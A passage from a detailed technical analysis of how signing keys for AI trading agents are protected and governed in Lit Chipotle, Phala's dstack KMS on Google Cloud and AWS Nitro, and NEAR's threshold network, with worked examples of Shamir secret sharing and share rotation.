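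A developer can reduce the damage by keeping deposits in a smart contract instead of the agent's wallet. The contract could carry out trades that the agent signs and let depositors withdraw their shares if the agent has signed nothing for 30 days. Losing the KMS would then stop the trading but wouldn't trap the money. If the contract also allowed only certain trades and no transfers to other addresses, someone who stole the agent's key couldn't simply empty the account, though they might still lose the money through bad trades.

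## How Lit Chipotle governs its keys with two of four signers

Lit Chipotle is a hosted service that keeps signing and encryption keys for other people's programs. Lit Protocol (2026) announced it on 26 February and promoted it to developers of AI agents. If the trading agent's developer uses Chipotle, the agent doesn't hold its own wallet key. To make a trade, the agent sends Chipotle a request that names its wallet and a short JavaScript program, called a Lit Action. Chipotle runs the action in an enclave, where the action can use the wallet's private key, and returns a signed transaction. A bug in the agent might still cause bad trades, but it can't leak the key because the agent never has it.

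Chipotle is a dstack application on Phala Cloud, and it gets its keys from Phala's on-chain KMS on Base. Lit chose the on-chain version so that Phala's backend couldn't decide alone which code gets the keys. Lit's application contract, at `0x3F91Deaf16FF7C823eE65081d6bAFA1cEea05FfC`, lists the approved versions of Chipotle.

Lit Protocol explains that Chipotle computes each wallet's signing and encryption keys from a root key and the wallet's derivation path whenever a request needs them, instead of storing them. Under dstack's design, an application receives only the keys for its own `app_id`, so this "root key" is probably Chipotle's application key, not the KMS's root key. It is still enough to compute every customer's wallet keys, so if one malicious version of Chipotle got onto the approved list, it could take every customer's money.

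### What a customer controls

Before Chipotle derives a key, it reads the customer's permissions from contracts on Base. A customer's account has groups, and each group lists wallets and the actions that may use them. An action's identifier is a hash of its code, so changing an approved action's code changes its identifier. The trading agent's group could contain its wallet and a single action that signs trades on one exchange. If the agent's API key could only run actions in that group, a thief who stole the key couldn't add an action that sends the money elsewhere.

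The account's owner can change these rules. In the simplest set-up, the owner is a wallet that Chipotle derives when the developer logs in by email, passkey or Google account through Stytch, a login company. Anyone who can log in as the developer can approve a new action and empty the trading agent's wallet. Lit describes a stricter set-up in which the account belongs to a Safe that requires approval from three of five signers.

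Each request includes the API key itself, which an impostor's server could copy. Lit Protocol originally advertised that customers needed only ordinary HTTP and no special software, but it now warns that nothing verifies the server when customers call it this way. Its software library verifies the server before the first request and again every ten minutes by checking the hardware's signature and the approvals on Base.

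### From a code change to a running release

A new version of Chipotle goes through these steps:

1. A developer merges a reviewed change into Lit's public code repository. GitHub's build service builds the container images, and Sigstore signs them and adds the signatures to a public log.
2. The build service computes the compose hash from a manifest that identifies each image by its hash. This avoids the flaw with image tags that zkSecurity found in dstack.
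3. An automated step proposes an `addComposeHash` transaction to Lit's Safe.
4. Two of the Safe's four signers approve the transaction, and somebody executes it.
5. A new CVM starts with the new manifest. The KMS finds the hash on the list and sends the CVM the same keys as its predecessor.
6. The old and new CVMs both answer requests for a short time, until the new one takes over.

Step 4 has to come before step 5, or the KMS would refuse the new CVM its keys.

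Lit Protocol asks each signer to make three checks before approving. The signer confirms that GitHub built Lit's images from a reviewed change, recomputes the compose hash from the manifest, and reviews the differences between the current release and the new one. Recomputing the hash is better than trusting the one Phala's backend supplies.

The first check depends on GitHub. A signature shows that GitHub's service built an image from Lit's repository, but the signers don't have to rebuild the image. An intruder who controlled the build service could add malicious code that isn't in the repository, and all three checks might still pass. One of the images, `dstack-ingress`, comes from the dstack project's repository, so a review of Lit's changes doesn't cover its code. This program decrypts incoming traffic, which includes customers' API keys.

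The Safe counts signatures but can't verify that anyone made the checks. Outsiders can repeat the checks because the source code, signature log and approvals are public, but they may finish after the new version has the keys.

Lit also tells customers that approving a hash without deploying it changes nothing. That is true of the service they use, but a thief could still boot the approved code on another listed machine.

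### Who the signers are

Lit doesn't publish the signers' names. An older copy of Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* describes the signers as "4 distinct Lit-controlled keys". Anyone can read the four addresses from the Safe at `0xF688411c0FFc300cAb33EB1dA651DBb3E6891098` and see which of them approved a release. But an address doesn't identify a person, and one person could hold two of the keys.

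There is no timelock, so an approval takes effect as soon as someone executes the transaction. The Safe also does not meet Phala's advice on multisigs, because one organisation controls all four keys and half of them are enough to approve a transaction.

The same Safe's signers could also take customers' money by changing account permissions. According to Lit Protocol, the Safe controls upgrades of AccountConfig, the contract that holds customers' permissions. Two signers could replace AccountConfig's code with a version that lets their own API key use any wallet. Chipotle would then read the false permission and sign the transfer while still running its published code. Even if the trading agent's developer had put the account under a three-of-five Safe, the transfer would not need approval from that Safe's signers. An investor who watches only for new compose hashes would miss this theft,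 so investors also need to watch AccountConfig's upgrades.

### When an old version has a known flaw

As with any dstack application, Chipotle's earlier releases stay approved until the contract's owner removes them, which requires two of Lit's signers. Phala tells developers to call `removeComposeHash` if they want to block rollbacks, but Lit relies on the old hashes to roll back quickly.

The following invented sequence shows the risk:

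| Date | Event | Versions that can get keys |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Lit's signers approve version A, and Lit deploys it | A |
| 8 February | The signers approve version B, which replaces A | A and B |
| 1 March | A researcher publishes a flaw in A that lets an action read other customers' keys; B doesn't have the flaw | A and B |
| 2 March | An intruder with access to a listed machine boots A under Chipotle's `app_id` and exploits the flaw | A and B |
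| 4 March | Two signers remove A's hash | B |

The intruder needs no signatures on 2 March, and the blockchain would show nothing about A between its approval in January and its removal in March.

Removing A's hash wouldn't undo the theft. Customers whose wallet keys leaked would need new wallets. If the flaw had exposed the key Chipotle uses to derive all wallets, Lit would have to move every customer to a new application contract.

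Lit says that every upgrade needs both governance approval and a separate deployment. A rollback needs only the deployment, so someone with access to Lit's deployment system could put all customers back on version A without a signer's help. Lit's software library wouldn't necessarily stop customers from connecting, because A's hash would still be approved. Customers can check for a rollback by comparing the compose hash that the library returns with that of Lit's current release.

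Lit could reduce this risk without giving up quick rollbacks. Each time the signers approve a release, they could keep the one before it and remove anything older. They would still have to remove the previous release promptly if someone found a flaw in it, but without a timelock, two signers can do that at once.

### Can Lit change the list by itself?

As a company, Lit Protocol can change the whitelist on its own, because it controls all four keys and needs only two. Its claim that it "cannot change the whitelist unilaterally" is therefore false, and so is the claim in its introduction for newcomers that the contracts and their multisig, not Lit, decide which version is trustworthy. The claim that no single employee can change the list is much more reasonable, provided that no one holds two keys.

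Phala's signers could also get Chipotle's keys by approving an altered operating system or KMS in the shared contract. Lit's verification guide lists the address of the Safe that owns this contract on Base as `0x3926658a072F82BAEa5e5a15e1Fed8a776F4a663` and its threshold as two of three. The two Safes have seven signing keys between them. If seven different people hold them, nine of the 21 possible pairs of signers could get Chipotle's keys released to malicious code, six at Lit and three at Phala. The other 12 pairs have one signer from each company, which would not meet either Safe's threshold.

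Lit Protocol's *Programmable credential access* offers to store passwords and API keys for AI agents, and promises of its strictest setting that "Nobody can read it out. Including us." The enclave has to decrypt such a secret to use it, so two signers could also approve a version of Chipotle that copies it. In October, *Lit Protocol gives an agent a secret it never sees* (2026) more carefully described Agent Keychain, an open-source application built on Lit. Its operator can't decrypt a secret or extend an agent's approval, but can refuse service or keep honouring an old approval until it expires. Those limits don't apply to the people who choose Chipotle's code.

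Lit could make its main claim true by giving two of the four keys to people outside the company and requiring three signatures. Lit's own signers would then need at least one outsider to agree, though Phala would keep its powers.

### Changes in 2026

Chipotle replaced a network called Naga, in which no single machine was meant to hold a whole key. According to Lit Protocol's *Now Live*, seven node operators generated Naga's keys together on 17 December 2025. Lit Protocol's *Naga Network Sunset & Lit v3 Transition* scheduled Naga to close on 1 April 2026, 105 days later. Lit made the change mainly to improve speed and reduce cost, since every signature on Naga required several machines.

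The change also removed a safeguard against bad releases. A multisig also had the final say over upgrades to Naga, but Lit Protocol first posted proposed builds on a forum for public comment. Chipotle's procedure has no comment period. Customers gained a public list of approved versions that the KMS enforces, but lost the independent operators and advance notice of upgrades.

Later in the year, Lit partly corrected its description of who controls what. An early copy of Lit Protocol's *Chain of Trust Reference* listed Lit's Safe as the administrator of both Lit's own contract and Phala's shared contract. Current pages list Phala's Safe as the administrator of the shared contract. The page on Lit's software library still describes Lit's multisig as approving both the application and the operating system, although Phala approves the operating system.

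Lit has also moved Chipotle from Intel's TDX to AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, and plans to retire the old Intel address on 31 December 2026. On AMD hardware, as Lit Protocol explains, the processor signs a value that the host sets when it starts the CVM. This value is a hash of a document that names the `app_id`, the compose hash and the source of the keys. Chipotle uses the same application contract on both kinds of hardware, so its keys should be the same too. While both remain in use, an attacker who could break either company's protection could get the keys. Closing the old address doesn't change the contract's list of machines, so Lit's signers also need to remove the Intel servers from it.

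### Running one's own Chipotle

Chipotle is open source, so a customer who doesn't want to depend on Lit's signers can run a separate copy. Lit Protocol tells such customers to deploy their own application contract and choose its owner, which could be a Safe with more signers or a timelock. A new Lit release doesn't change the customer's copy until that owner approves it. The customer also deploys the permission contracts, so Lit can't affect the copy through its control of AccountConfig.

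If the copy still gets its keys from Phala's on-chain KMS, the answers to the five questions change as follows:

| Question | Lit's hosted service | The customer's own copy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get the keys released to different code? | Two of Lit's four signers, or two of Phala's three | The owner the customer chose, or two of Phala's three signers |
| Who can read the root key? | Nobody in normal operation, but two of Phala's signers could approve a KMS that reveals it | The same |
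| Who can replace the KMS? | Phala | The same |
| What happens if the operator disappears? | If Lit stops the service, customers can't sign with their wallets | Lit's closure has no immediate effect, but the copy still needs Phala's KMS when it restarts |
| What can outsiders see? | Every approved hash, the signers' addresses, and Lit's source code and signed images | Every approved hash, but the code behind it only if the customer publishes it |

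The customer can't move existing wallets to the new application contract because that contract has different keys. While Lit's service was still running, the trading agent would have to send its money to a new address and decrypt any data it had encrypted under the old keys.

Self-hosting also means taking over Lit's work, including builds, monitoring, blockchain connections and a plan for rollbacks. Lit recommends its hosted service for most teams. For a company that uses Chipotle to protect its own money, control over releases may justify the effort. The trading agent's depositors would gain much less if the developer became the only signer, because the developer alone could then approve a version that takes their money, whereas Lit's service requires approval from two signers.

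## Running one's own key service on Google Cloud and AWS Nitro

A team that doesn't want to depend on Phala's signers can run the KMS itself. It can avoid buying TDX servers by using dstack-cloud, an extension of dstack that Phala maintains for rented machines. The KMS runs in a CVM on Google Cloud and supplies keys to applications in other Google CVMs and in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The KMS can't run in a Nitro Enclave because these enclaves lose all their data when they stop.

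Phala's *Run a dstack-kms CVM on GCP* offers a team that runs its own key service "full control over key policy". The team deploys its own copy of the shared KMS contract and starts a KMS node. It then adds the node's operating system image, KMS measurement and device ID to the contract, and has the node generate root keys. The team must also configure its applications to use this node, because the KMS address in dstack-cloud's sample settings belongs to a service Phala offers for quick starts and testing.

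### What protects the root keys on Google's disk

The team creates the KMS with the option `--key-provider tpm`. A TPM is a security chip that guards keys and records how a computer booted, in registers called PCRs. Google supplies a virtual one (a vTPM), which is software that does the same job. dstack's walkthrough describes how the KMS uses it:

1. On the first boot, the CVM generates a random disk key.
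2. The vTPM seals this key under a rule that ties it to PCRs 0, 2 and 14.
3. The CVM formats an encrypted disk with the key and stores both root keys there.
4. At each later boot, the vTPM checks the three registers. It releases the disk key if they match, and otherwise the disk stays locked.

As Google Cloud explains, malware that overwrites part of the kernel changes the measurements, so the disk key stays sealed. A thief who copies only the disk can't decrypt it either.

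This doesn't protect the root keys from Google. Someone at Google who could read the vTPM's internal state could recover the disk key, decrypt a copy of the disk and read `root-k256.key` without breaking TDX. No blockchain would record the theft. Phala's threat model lists the cloud platform as untrusted because the hardware prevents the platform from reading memory. That reasoning applies to a running KMS but not to its disk, so the team has to trust Google as well as Intel. On its own server, the team could use dstack's local key provider, which doesn't involve Google.

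The seal can also lock out the team. In Phala's upgrade procedure, the operator stops the KMS, selects a new operating system image and redeploys, which should take one or two minutes. But a new image would probably change at least one of the three registers, which would keep the disk locked. Under the same procedure, the operator bootstraps again if the KMS image has changed. Bootstrapping generates new root keys, so the trading agent would restart with a new, empty wallet, and nobody could derive the old wallet's key.

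A safer way to upgrade is to start the new version as a second node, let it copy the root keys, and only then stop the first. Deleting the KMS's virtual machine would probably destroy its vTPM too, so anyone with enough rights in the team's Google Cloud project could accidentally destroy every agent's keys.

### Who signs the evidence

A KMS that serves both clouds checks three kinds of signed statement. Phala's *Attestation Integration* describes them:

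| Statement | Where it comes from | How the KMS checks the signature | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDX quote | Google CVM | Intel's certificates and security data | Firmware, operating system and compose hash |
| vTPM quote | The same CVM | Google's certificates | The boot sequence, as recorded in PCRs |
| Nitro attestation document | Nitro Enclave | Amazon's root certificates | The enclave image, including the application |

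On Google Cloud, an application needs both of the first two. Its CVM gets the TDX quote first, then asks the vTPM to sign a statement that includes the quote's hash:

qualifying data = SHA-256(TDX quote)

The KMS recomputes this hash after checking the two signatures. A match doesn't ensure that both statements come from the same CVM, although Phala says it does, because the vTPM's statement identifies the TDX quote but the TDX quote doesn't identify the vTPM. An attacker could take a quote from another machine to a rented Google server and have the vTPM there sign the quote's hash. The KMS could make this harder by checking that both statements describe the same boot. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which also links the chip maker's evidence to the cloud provider's, notes that the TDX and vTPM measurements overlap, but Phala's list of checks doesn't include comparing them.

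Google's signature is still useful as evidence of where the machine is. Flashbots argues that users must include the hosting provider in their trust model, since someone with physical access to a server can break an enclave's protection.

On Nitro, Amazon runs the host and also issues the certificates used to attest the enclave. It could therefore sign a false attestation document containing the measurements of an approved image, and the KMS would send that application's keys. An agent whose contract approves only code for Google CVMs should be safe from this, because false evidence would need signatures that trace back to both Intel and Google.

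### How a Nitro Enclave gets its keys

To run the trading agent on Nitro, the developer packages it in an image with `dstack-util`, a small program that requests the keys. Amazon's build tool produces three measurements: PCR0 for the whole image, PCR1 for the kernel and boot files, and PCR2 for the application. Phala combines them into one value:

OS_IMAGE_HASH = SHA-256(PCR0 ‖ PCR1 ‖ PCR2)

The team adds this hash to the KMS contract. The application contract must also approve the image and either list the machine or allow any device. When the enclave starts, `dstack-util` sends the attestation document to the KMS through a proxy on the host, because Nitro Enclaves have no network connection of their own.

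This is stricter than dstack's usual arrangement in one respect. The hash covers the application's files, not just the names of its container images, so moving a tag in an image registry can't change the program.

The image also contains the KMS's address and root certificate, so the host can't connect the agent to a different KMS undetected. However, Phala's instructions have the developer download that certificate with a `curl` option that turns off the server identity check. An attacker who controlled the connection both during the download and later could substitute their own certificate and supply the agent with keys they already knew. The developer should get the certificate over a verified connection.

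Nitro has no guest agent, so the application must manage its own keys. Phala says that either the project template writes them to a file inside the enclave or helper scripts capture them on the host. The second method would give the keys to whoever administers the Amazon server. The enclave would still pass attestation, because exporting the keys would be part of the approved program. Signers therefore need to check whether an image exports keys before they approve it.

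### How many people must agree, and how long others have

Phala describes three governance models for the KMS contract. It recommends the first for development, the second for simple production systems and the third for production generally.

| Owner | People who must agree to a change | Time for others to object |
|---|---|---|
| Single administrator | One | None |
| Timelock only | One, if a single wallet can propose changes | 24 to 72 hours |
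| Safe multisig with a timelock | Four of five, four of six, or five of seven | 24 to 72 hours |

The numbers in the last row follow from Phala's advice to have five to seven signers and require at least two thirds of them to sign. The delays are the ones Phala recommends for production, while for test networks it suggests one to four hours. Its sample script sets a delay of one day.

Suppose a timelock owns both of the team's contracts, and four of six signers schedule a new version of the trading agent at noon on Monday. With the 48-hour delay that Phala uses as an example, the KMS will not send keys to the new version until somebody executes the change, at noon on Wednesday or later. With a timelock but no multisig, one person could start the same two-day wait. With neither, a single administrator could get the KMS to send keys to the new version within seconds.

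Signers who object to a change may not be able to stop it. Phala tells them to withhold their signatures and raise their concerns with the other signers. Phala's script uses OpenZeppelin's timelock, which also lets a proposer cancel a waiting change. But if the proposer is the Safe, cancelling also takes four signatures, so the two dissenters can't do it alone.

Dissenters and depositors also have to notice the change in time. Phala's monitoring guide puts new proposals and newly registered measurements in its lowest alert category, with a response on the next business day, but a proposal to revoke an important measurement triggers an immediate page. These priorities protect against outages better than against theft. If dishonest signers scheduled a malicious version at 6 p.m. on a Friday with a 24-hour delay, they could collect the keys on Saturday evening, before anyone had read the alert.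 A 72-hour delay would last until Monday evening, leaving Monday's working hours to respond.

The delay might not apply to the agent's code. Phala's deployment script transfers only the KMS contract to the timelock. On Google Cloud, the list of approved compose hashes is in the application contract, which would stay with its existing owner. If that owner is one developer, that developer can approve new code without delay. On Nitro, a new image also has to be on the KMS contract's list, so the timelock delays it.

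The timelock has to own both contracts, because a Safe that owns a contract directly can change it immediately. Phala's governance checklist confusingly says the Safe should own them. An investor should call `owner()` on both contracts instead of relying on the team's description of its governance.

### Colluding signers and covert deployers

Phala's threat model includes two threats from people with authority over the system, one of which is collusion among signers. As with Phala's own contract, the stated residual risk is that enough signers collude to reach the threshold.

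Phala's advice to choose signers from at least two organisations doesn't prevent one organisation from reaching the threshold. If four of six signers work for the same company, that company can approve anything without anyone else's agreement. Limiting each organisation to three signers would prevent this.

The other threat is the covert upgrade that Zhou and Yin described. The defence is again that someone must register the new code's measurements. The stated remaining risk is that the deployer gets them through governance undetected.

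That defence works well on Nitro. On Google Cloud it works only if the manifest identifies container images by their hashes, but the manifest in Phala's quick-start guide uses the tag `nginx:latest`. When a single team writes the agent and controls the contracts, it can approve its own deployments.

### When one team replaces Phala

Phala's signers have no authority over a KMS contract that the team owns, so they can't approve an altered operating system or KMS there. A court order against Phala wouldn't give anyone the trading agent's keys.

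It is harder to avoid depending on Phala's software. The sample configuration gets the KMS image from `cr.kvin.wang/dstack-kms:latest`, on a domain that appears to belong to Kevin Wang, a Phala developer. If whoever controls that registry replaced the image tagged `latest` and the KMS downloaded it at its next restart, the new program could read the root keys from the unlocked disk. A team that wants independence should build the image itself, which the guide explains how to do, and refer to it by its hash.

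Checking the operating system is harder. Phala says version 0.6.0-test is a test release and that reproducible build scripts for it are not yet available. Until they are, the team can't rebuild the image from source and compare it with the released one.

Self-hosting a KMS can concentrate power in one developer. With Phala's on-chain KMS, a developer who owns an agent's contract can take that agent's wallet, but needs Phala's signers to get the root keys. If the same developer owns both the agent's contract and the contract of a self-hosted KMS, one private key is enough to approve an altered KMS and take the wallets of every agent it serves. The team could reduce this risk by transferring ownership of the KMS contract to outside signers, perhaps from several companies that share the service.

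Recovery also depends on the team. If someone may have stolen the root keys, Phala's runbook says to do the following:

1. Stop the KMS.
2. Review which applications received keys.
3. Replace the affected keys.
4. Start a new KMS and register its measurements.
5. Revoke the old measurements.
6. Restart the applications with the new KMS.

This list leaves out the trading agent's most urgent step, which is to send its money to a safe address before the thief does. The agent has to do this before the restart, because afterward it will have a different wallet. If a timelock owns the KMS contract, registering the new KMS would also take another one to three days.

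### The state of testing

Phala's overview of dstack-cloud lists both Google Cloud and Nitro as available, but Phala's *E2E Test Report* gives no results for any of its 11 tests. The report covers version 0.6.0-test with contracts on Base's test network. Ten tests are marked "In progress", including starting a KMS, delivering keys on both platforms, revoking a measurement and carrying a change through the timelock. The eleventh, copying root keys between KMS nodes, is marked "Planned". A team needs to be able to copy these keys to upgrade its KMS or survive the loss of a machine without losing its agents' wallets.

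In late November 2026, Phala's *Release Notes* still listed 0.6.0, the initial release, as the current version of dstack-cloud. The upgrade guide uses 0.7.0 in a sample command, but the release notes have no entry for it. Until the copying test has a result, a team that plans to protect other people's money with its own KMS should first use an empty wallet to rehearse an upgrade and the loss of a node.

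## Splitting the root key across threshold nodes

A self-hosted KMS, like Phala's, keeps a complete root key on every node, so each extra node gives an attacker another copy to steal. A threshold scheme avoids this by splitting a secret among *n* nodes so that any *t* of them can use it and fewer than *t* learn nothing about it. The NEAR blockchain has a threshold network that can sign transactions for agents hosted on Phala Cloud. dstack's designers have been describing such a network since 2024.

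### Shamir's secret sharing

Adi Shamir published the method behind most threshold schemes in 1979. It works because three points determine a parabola but two don't.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any three of five nodes should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Whoever sets up the scheme, called the dealer, writes a polynomial whose constant term is the secret and whose other coefficients are random:

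f(x) = 7 + 4x + 2x² (mod 17)

Node 1 receives f(1), node 2 receives f(2), and so on, so the five shares are 13, 6, 3, 4 and 9. To recover the secret, three nodes multiply their shares by fixed numbers, called Lagrange coefficients, and add the results. The coefficients depend only on which nodes take part. For nodes 1, 2 and 3 they are 3, −3 and 1:

3·13 − 3·6 + 1·3 = 24 = 7 (mod 17)

Nodes 1 and 2 can't recover the secret alone. They can work out from their shares that it is 4 more than node 3's share, but that share could be any of 17 numbers, each giving a different secret. Real systems use a prime of roughly 256 bits, which makes guessing infeasible.

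The dealer is the weak point because it knows the secret. In distributed key generation, each node chooses its own random polynomial and sends each other node a different point on it. A node's share is the sum of the points it receives and its own point. The secret is the sum of the polynomials' constant terms, which nobody adds up. According to *NEAR MPC*, NEAR One's overview of the network, NEAR's nodes generate their shares this way, and the full key never exists on any machine.

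### Rebuilding the key or computing with the shares

Nodes can use their shares in two ways. In the first, they send the shares to one enclave, which rebuilds the root key, derives the trading agent's keys and then erases the root key. This protects the stored key, because a thief who copies two of the five disks in the example learns nothing about it. But the enclave briefly holds the whole root key, and an attacker who can read its memory during that time gets every agent's keys.

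Alternatively, each node can do part of the calculation with its own share and send out only the result. This is a form of multi-party computation (MPC), in which several machines compute a result without showing each other their inputs. NIST, the US standards agency, describes threshold schemes as keeping the secret divided even during the computation. The two designs are easy to confuse because both may start with Shamir's method. MetaMask, a wallet company, sells both, and according to its documentation, they differ only in that one rebuilds the user's private key at login.

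Computing with shares is easy when the calculation is linear, which means that it only adds secrets or multiplies them by public numbers. In the example, suppose the nodes want five times the secret. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 each multiply their own share by 5 and get 65, 30 and 15. The usual coefficients give:

3·65 − 3·30 + 1·15 = 120 = 1 (mod 17)

The right answer is 5·7 = 35, which is also 1 modulo 17. The nodes computed it without revealing the 7 or any of their shares.

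### NEAR's confidential key derivation

NEAR One uses the same property to give an enclave a key that depends only on the application's identity. It calls the method confidential key derivation. The network has a master secret, *msk*, which exists only as shares, and node *i* holds the share *xᵢ*. The public key is pk = msk·G, where *G* is a standard point on an elliptic curve. A function *H* turns text into another point on the curve. The application's key is:

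key = msk · H(pk, app_id)

This is a BLS signature, which is deterministic, so the same application always gets the same key. NEAR's network previously produced only ECDSA and EdDSA signatures. Its versions of both include fresh randomness, so an application that used one as its disk key couldn't open the disk after a restart.

If the trading agent used this service, it would get its key as follows:

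1. The agent generates a temporary key pair, *a* and A = a·G. It sends *A* and its attestation to a smart contract that its developer has deployed.
2. The developer's contract verifies the attestation and passes *A* to the network's own contract, which takes the account ID of the developer's contract as the `app_id`.
3. Each participating node picks a random number *yᵢ* and computes Yᵢ = yᵢ·G and Cᵢ = xᵢ·H(pk, app_id) + yᵢ·A. The first term of *Cᵢ* is the node's part of the key, and the second hides it.
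4. Each node multiplies its *Yᵢ* and *Cᵢ* by its own Lagrange coefficient and sends the results to one of the nodes, the coordinator. The coordinator adds them up to get *Y* and *C* and publishes both on the blockchain.
5. The agent computes C − a·Y. The hiding terms cancel, leaving msk·H(pk, app_id).

Only the enclave can finish step 5, because it requires *a*, which never leaves the enclave. The developer's contract can also send a text label with the request, so one application can get separate keys for its disk and its wallet.

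The agent has to check the result, because a dishonest coordinator could choose *y* and *C* itself and send Y = y·G. The agent would then compute C − a·Y, which equals C − y·A. The coordinator knows all three of these values, so it would know the agent's "key". To prevent this, the agent uses a pairing, a function *e* that takes two curve points and lets a multiplier move from one to the other. With a second standard point *G₂*, in which the public key is also expressed, it tests whether:

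e(key, G₂) = e(H(pk, app_id), pk)

Only the correct key passes the check. In February 2026, NEAR One planned a variant that would let anyone check the encrypted result before it reached the agent. By June, the network's code repository, NEAR's *MPC*, listed both variants as supported.

The calculation needs only one round of messages between the nodes and the coordinator. Lit Protocol gave up its threshold network, Naga, partly because every signature needed several machines, but that objection is weaker here because an agent that runs continuously for a month needs its key only once.

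### Why HKDF is a poor fit

dstack derives keys with HKDF, which is built from SHA-256 hashes, and hashes are designed to destroy the simple relationships that threshold nodes rely on. Even squaring goes wrong in the small example. If nodes 1, 2 and 3 square their shares and combine them as before, they get 0, but the square of the secret is 49, or 15 modulo 17. SHA-256 is far less orderly than squaring, and HKDF runs it at least four times for each key.

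Nodes can still compute HKDF together, but they have to simulate the hash's logic gates. *A Two-Party Hierarchical Deterministic Wallets in Practice* describes a two-party method for a similar hash-based derivation in wallets. The method runs a garbled-circuit protocol twice, in which one party encrypts a circuit of gates and the other evaluates it, and then securely compares the results. A KMS with five nodes would need a more general protocol.

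Signing networks often derive keys by addition instead:

derived key = root key + h

Here *h* is a public hash of the application's identity, and each node adds it to its own share. Anyone who learns a derived key can subtract *h* to get the root key. The method is safe in a network that signs with its derived keys and never releases them, but in dstack, which sends applications their keys, it would let any developer calculate the root key. NEAR One's BLS method doesn't have this problem, because nobody knows a practical way to calculate *msk* from msk·H(pk, app_id).

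HKDF is suitable once a key has reached the enclave. The trading agent could get one secret from NEAR's network and run HKDF on it locally to derive keys for its disk and wallets.

### What dstack has developed and what it has released

In their 2024 draft, Zhou and Yin wrote that a KMS does so little work that threshold key generation and derivation would not raise performance concerns. That seems optimistic for a system that uses HKDF. In September 2025, Zhou and colleagues wrote, "We have developed two complementary implementations". One was simple duplication, and the other used Shamir's scheme to split the root key across several nodes so that compromising *t* − 1 of them wouldn't expose it. They don't give the number of nodes or the threshold, or explain how nodes that hold only shares would compute HKDF, so their threshold version may have rebuilt the key inside an enclave.

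Phala's 2026 documentation lists MPC as a future plan in both the dstack-cloud test report and the threat model. The test report calls the root key "single-point" and warns that all keys are at risk if someone compromises the KMS enclave. A third page mentions "MPC key generation" as part of dstack's core design, but the service described there generates its root keys inside its own enclave.

These accounts are compatible if "developed" meant a prototype. As of late 2026, there is no sign of a released dstack KMS that splits its root key, so an investor should assume that every node serving the trading agent has a complete copy. (EigenCompute, a competing host for enclave applications, planned a threshold KMS for early 2026, according to EigenCloud's *EigenCompute KMS*, but by July EigenCloud's *Security and Trust Model* still listed it as in development, with EigenLabs as the only operator.)

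Phala could switch an existing service to a threshold design by splitting the current root key. Every agent would keep its wallet, but Phala couldn't prove that nobody had kept an old copy of the full key. If the nodes instead generated a new root key together, no full copy would ever exist, but every agent would have to move its money to a new wallet. Replacing HKDF with a method like NEAR's would also give every agent new keys, even if the root key stayed the same.

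### Replacing the shares without changing the key

An attacker who can't break into three nodes at once might break into them one at a time over a year. Share rotation, also called proactive refresh, makes old shares useless without changing the secret.

To rotate shares, the nodes add a random polynomial whose constant term is zero. In the example, they could add g(x) = 5x + x²:

| Node | Old share | g(x) modulo 17 | New share |
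|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 16 | 8 |

The new shares of nodes 1, 2 and 3 give 3·2 − 3·3 + 10 = 7, so the secret hasn't changed. A thief who took the shares of nodes 1 and 2 before the rotation and that of node 3 afterwards would calculate 3·13 − 3·6 + 10 = 31, which is 14 modulo 17 and therefore wrong. In practice, every node contributes part of the random polynomial so that none knows all of it. The nodes also have to delete their old shares, since three old ones still give the secret.

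Rotating the shares also leaves every key derived from the root unchanged, so the trading agent would keep its wallet and wouldn't need to restart. Zhou and colleagues describe share rotation as a feature of their threshold version. After a leak, the remedy is to replace the root key itself, which they treat as a separate procedure that requires applications to re-encrypt their data.

In this design, only the governance contract can start either kind of rotation, and new KMS nodes must be registered in that contract before they can join. If the threshold version gave shares to new nodes under the same rules, the contract's owner could approve an altered KMS build, add three nodes that run it and collect three shares. The threshold would still protect the root key from an intruder, but not from the owner. A network can prevent this by letting its existing nodes decide who joins, as NEAR's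 network does.

### Shade Agents on Phala Cloud

Developers use NEAR's Shade Agent Framework to build agents that run in enclaves and hold assets on several blockchains. NEAR's announcement, *Shade Agents*, described groups of agents that share control of one key. By default, the agents run on Phala Cloud, and therefore on dstack. According to NEAR's *Terminology*, they contain Phala's key provider but don't use it. Instead, they get signatures from Chain Signatures, NEAR's threshold network.

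If the trading agent were a Shade Agent, it would make a trade as follows:

1. When it boots, the agent generates a new private key for a temporary NEAR account. It gets a quote that includes the account's ID and calls `register_agent` on its agent contract.
2. The contract verifies the quote. It checks six measurements, which cover the virtual hardware, operating system, key provider and application, and also checks the machine's identifier, called a PPID.
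3. The agent asks the contract for a signature on an Ethereum transaction. The contract confirms that the registration hasn't expired and that the agent's measurements and machine are still approved.
4. The contract forwards the request to the threshold network, whose nodes produce the signature together. The agent sends the signed transaction to Ethereum.

The money belongs to an address tied to the agent contract, and that address stays the same when the agent's temporary key changes at every reboot. Phala's signers can't release the wallet key, because Phala's KMS doesn't have it. If they ran an altered operating system, its measurements should differ from those in the agent's own contract, and the agent couldn't register.

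Anyone who broke into the agent's enclave could request signatures but couldn't copy the wallet key. The contract can also restrict what the agent may sign, for example by limiting the amount or the contracts it may call. NEAR's *Agent Contract* guide strongly recommends such limits because they still work if the enclave fails.

By default, the framework's command-line tool approves every Phala Cloud machine, so anyone who boots the approved code on one of them may be able to register another copy. An owner can remove a compromised agent, but it can register again with a valid attestation unless the owner also withdraws approval from its machine. The contract also has a local testing mode that checks a list of accounts instead of an attestation. If a developer left that mode on, someone with a listed account could use an ordinary laptop to request signatures.

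NEAR's *Shade Agents (deprecated)* announced that NEAR would stop maintaining the framework after 19 April 2026. The code is still open source, but teams that use it have to make their own fixes. The threshold network is a separate service and is still running.

### Who runs NEAR's network

As of 1 May 2026, the network had eight nodes and a threshold of five, according to notes by alinush (2026), a cryptographer who examined its public records. *HSP-007 Execution*, a register kept by NEAR's governance body, House of Stake, lists the operators as NEAR One, Blacksand, Luganodes, Aurora, Staking4all, Node Monster, Everstake and Stakin. alinush counts NEAR One and Aurora as affiliated with NEAR and the other six as independent.

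The number of nodes has changed several times:

| From | Nodes | Threshold | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | 8 | 5 | Earliest vote recorded for the current contract |
| 17 September 2025 | 10 | 7 | Everstake and Stakin joined |
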